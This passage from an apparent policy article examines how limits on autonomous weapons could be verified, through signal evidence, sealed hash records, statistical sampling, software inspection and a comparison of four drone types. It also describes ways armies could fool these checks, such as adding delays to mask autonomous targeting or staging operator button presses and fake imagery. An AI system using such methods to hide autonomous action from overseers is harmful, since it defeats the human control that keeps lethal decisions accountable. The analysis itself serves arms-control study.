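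The absence of a radio signal is just as ambiguous. The drone may have been flying to preset coordinates, following a truck that its pilot had marked before the link failed, or receiving commands through a fibre-optic cable.

The drone's behaviour after losing its link is better evidence. If it abandons the marked truck and attacks another, software probably chose the second truck, though perhaps by mistake. Altmann suggests two more warning signs: reactions that seem too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. If 50 drones turned towards 50 different vehicles within a second of a convoy appearing, human control would be hard to believe. An army could disguise this by programming a delay of a few seconds, but would lose some of the advantage of acting quickly.

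### Sealed engagement records

Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon has no autonomous mode. They propose checking its attacks afterwards, using records that the army can't secretly change. They wrote their 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that advocates a ban. The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. A control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and commander.
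2. Software converts the record into a hash, a short string of characters. Changing the record even slightly produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", a recorder whose design is open to inspection, stores the hash and the time of the attack command.
4. The control station sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired.
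5. An international organisation regularly collects the hashes, while the state keeps the original records.
6. If someone questions an attack, the state hands over the record, and the organisation checks that it produces the same hash.

Mittelsteadt shows how much a hash conceals by converting the Book of Genesis, almost 40,000 words in the King James Version, into 64 characters.

Altmann suggests that the organisation wait months, perhaps a year, before requesting a record, so that an enemy can't use it in the current fighting. He expects the extra equipment to be cheap, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

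The organisation wouldn't have to check every attack. If a share *p* of attacks broke the rule and it examined *n* records at random, its chance of finding at least one violation would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of attacks broke the rule, checking 300 records would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. That chance would be almost the same for 10,000 attacks as for a million.

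Checking a sample of recorded attacks works only if the records are complete and honest. An army could keep some drones off the register, so that their attacks never entered the sample. Nuclear inspectors have had a similar problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes a system that concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, though none of the programmes it missed produced a weapon. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, propose combining the records with inspections and national intelligence, which should at least reveal large violations.

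Forgery is harder to rule out than later tampering. A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it, but the record could have been false from the start. An army could let software choose every target and have an operator press a button each time, and the video of the operator's hands would look genuine. The army could also feed fake images into the recorder, though it would have to produce them before the box sealed the record.

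Compliance is also hard to verify for small attack drones, because they destroy their own recorders. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station just before impact, but a jammer might block the transmission during the last few hundred metres. The record could then show which truck the pilot had marked, but not whether the drone hit it. Altmann acknowledges that the scheme still needs rules for weapons that destroy themselves and systematic study of how states might cheat.

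### Looking inside the weapon

Under Mittelsteadt's proposals, an army would let inspectors examine the part of a weapon that fires it and keep the rest of the code secret. The inspectors would trace where a command to fire could come from. If a secret part could send one, they would have to assume that AI might be in control. If only the operator's console could send one, a person would have to press the button, though possibly without looking carefully at the target. Mittelsteadt expects many existing weapons would need substantial changes before inspectors could separate the parts this way.

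Inspectors could also look for specialised AI chips, but Mittelsteadt notes that ordinary processors may be enough for small drones. Finding a specialised chip wouldn't show whether the army used it only for terminal guidance or also to select targets, because a chip that can follow a marked truck may also be able to pick one out.

After an inspection, a hash of the approved software would reveal any later change. But every update would change the hash, even if it only fixed a fault in the battery display. An army that often changed its software to cope with new jamming would need constant inspections.

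Another option is a sensor that learns the faint electromagnetic signals a weapon's electronics emit and raises an alarm if the pattern changes. Mittelsteadt cites DARPA-funded research in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. But if the sensors wrongly flagged just 1 percent of 10,000 unchanged drones each day, inspectors would have 100 false alarms to investigate. Jamming and worn circuits could also alter the signals.

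Recent verification proposals mostly concern advanced AI that companies develop in large data centres. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests tracking or modifying the hardware, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines ways for states to check each other's hardware and code. Such methods might help verify command software that runs in a data centre and picks targets for many drones, but they would do little to verify target-recognition software that can run on a single cheap drone.

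The US Senate Armed Services Committee's 2026 proposal is closer to Gubrud and Altmann's idea because it would require weapons to record how they selected their targets. The US would keep the records, but the Pentagon could give hashes of them to an outside organisation without revealing their contents.

Secrecy would still be a problem when someone asked to see a record. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that each additional assurance in AI verification may expose valuable information, and that protecting this information leaves more doubt. A drone's video could reveal how far away its software can recognise a tank and how it responds to jamming. Waiting a year to share the video would keep the plan of a particular attack secret at the time, but what it revealed about the drone would still be useful if the army was flying the same model.

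### Four machines

| Machine | Counting | Observing its use | Inferring control from the link | Inspecting software or records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large uncrewed submarine | Fairly easy with port access | Very hard: few witnesses, and wreckage may be in deep water | Little help, since it usually has no link | Possible after it returns, but very secret |
| Drone boat | Harder, since it fits in a shed | Often possible from ships, shore or video | Some help from satellite connection logs | Possible if it returns or someone captures it |
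| Small attack drone | Almost impossible | Many witnesses, but they can't see who chose the target | Ambiguous because of jamming and fibre | Too many to inspect, and most destroy their recorders |
| Armed ground robot | Possible, but a supply robot can become an armed one | Often possible from drones overhead | Ambiguous for the same reasons as small drones | Good if someone recovers the robot |

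Larger vehicles are easier for satellites to detect. In a commercial image with pixels 30 centimetres across, a 12-metre submarine on the surface is 40 pixels long, a seven-metre drone boat about 23, and a two-metre ground robot about seven. A small quadcopter may fill a single pixel. Any of them can be hidden under a roof, but a large submarine also needs a dock, a crane or a mothership. Analysts spotted China's probable motherships at shipyards, although China had not declared the programme.

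Counting submarines reveals little about what they do after they dive. Russia and Ukraine still disagree about whether underwater drones damaged a Russian submarine at Novorossiysk in December 2025, even though that attack happened in a port. In the open ocean, investigators might not even know which country's vessel had attacked. If an uncrewed submarine returned, its records could be excellent evidence, but they would also reveal its route and which sounds its sensors could detect.

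Drone boats leave more evidence. Other vessels may film them, and a satellite company may know whether a boat was connected when it attacked. If it wasn't, that would help rule out continuous remote control, but someone could still have chosen the target before launch. Port inspections would miss many of these boats, since Ukraine can launch them from a beach.

Small drones are too numerous to inspect one by one. Ukraine's purchase figures for 2024 imply a total of about two million. If each inspection took an hour, 1,000 inspectors would need about a year, and the army could change a drone's software the day after it was inspected.

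Yet small drones can leave a lot of evidence once fighting begins. About a tenth of the sorties by Jajcay's team failed for technical reasons, and an enemy could recover some of those drones intact. If one drone in ten carried forbidden software, examining 30 at random would give a 96 percent chance of finding it, provided that the drones didn't erase their memories. That would be enough to show a violation if the rule banned the software itself, but if it banned only the software's use, investigators would also have to show that the software had been used, the same problem the UN panel faced in Libya.

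Armed ground robots should be easier to investigate after an attack. They move slowly under constant drone surveillance, and a robot stuck in a crater may still have its computer and recorder. But soldiers can mount a turret on a supply robot, so an inspector who counted only armed robots before a war could miss most of those that could be armed later.

Compliance is probably hardest to verify in advance for small attack drones. An army could make thousands of them autonomous with one software update, and its enemy might not detect the change in time to respond effectively, as Nitze's standard for verification requires. Compliance in a single wartime attack is harder to verify for an uncrewed submarine than for a drone, because there may be no witness, wreckage or signal.

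### When rules are hard both to agree and to verify

Rules for small attack drones are likely to be hard to agree on and verify. Armies already depend on these drones, and accepting a limit is riskier when they can't tell whether an enemy is keeping to it. Governments can also use verification as an excuse to reject limits. Altmann notes that some opponents of earlier arms-control agreements did this to avoid opposing arms control openly. He found in 2024 that verification was not yet prominent in the debate on autonomous weapons, so concerns about it don't explain most of the resistance so far. Those concerns may become more important when the CCW's experts draft their instrument in 2027 and 2028.

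Nobody could easily check whether a submerged weapon was able to select people as targets, but navies have little reason to build one that does, so they could accept a ban on such weapons without much verification. A ban on following another state's missile submarines would be harder to accept without verification, because cheating could bring a large military advantage and the victim might never notice.

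Ground robots are a more promising case for a strict rule, since armies don't yet depend on robots that select people as targets, and investigators would have a fair chance of recovering evidence. Verification would still depend heavily on evidence from after fighting began, because before then an army could test the forbidden software on a few robots indoors and keep it ready for the rest.

The easiest rules to verify for drone boats would concern behaviour that other ships can see. Two navies might agree to keep their boats at least 500 metres from each other's crewed warships in peacetime. A warship could record a violation on its own radar, whether a person or software was steering the boat.
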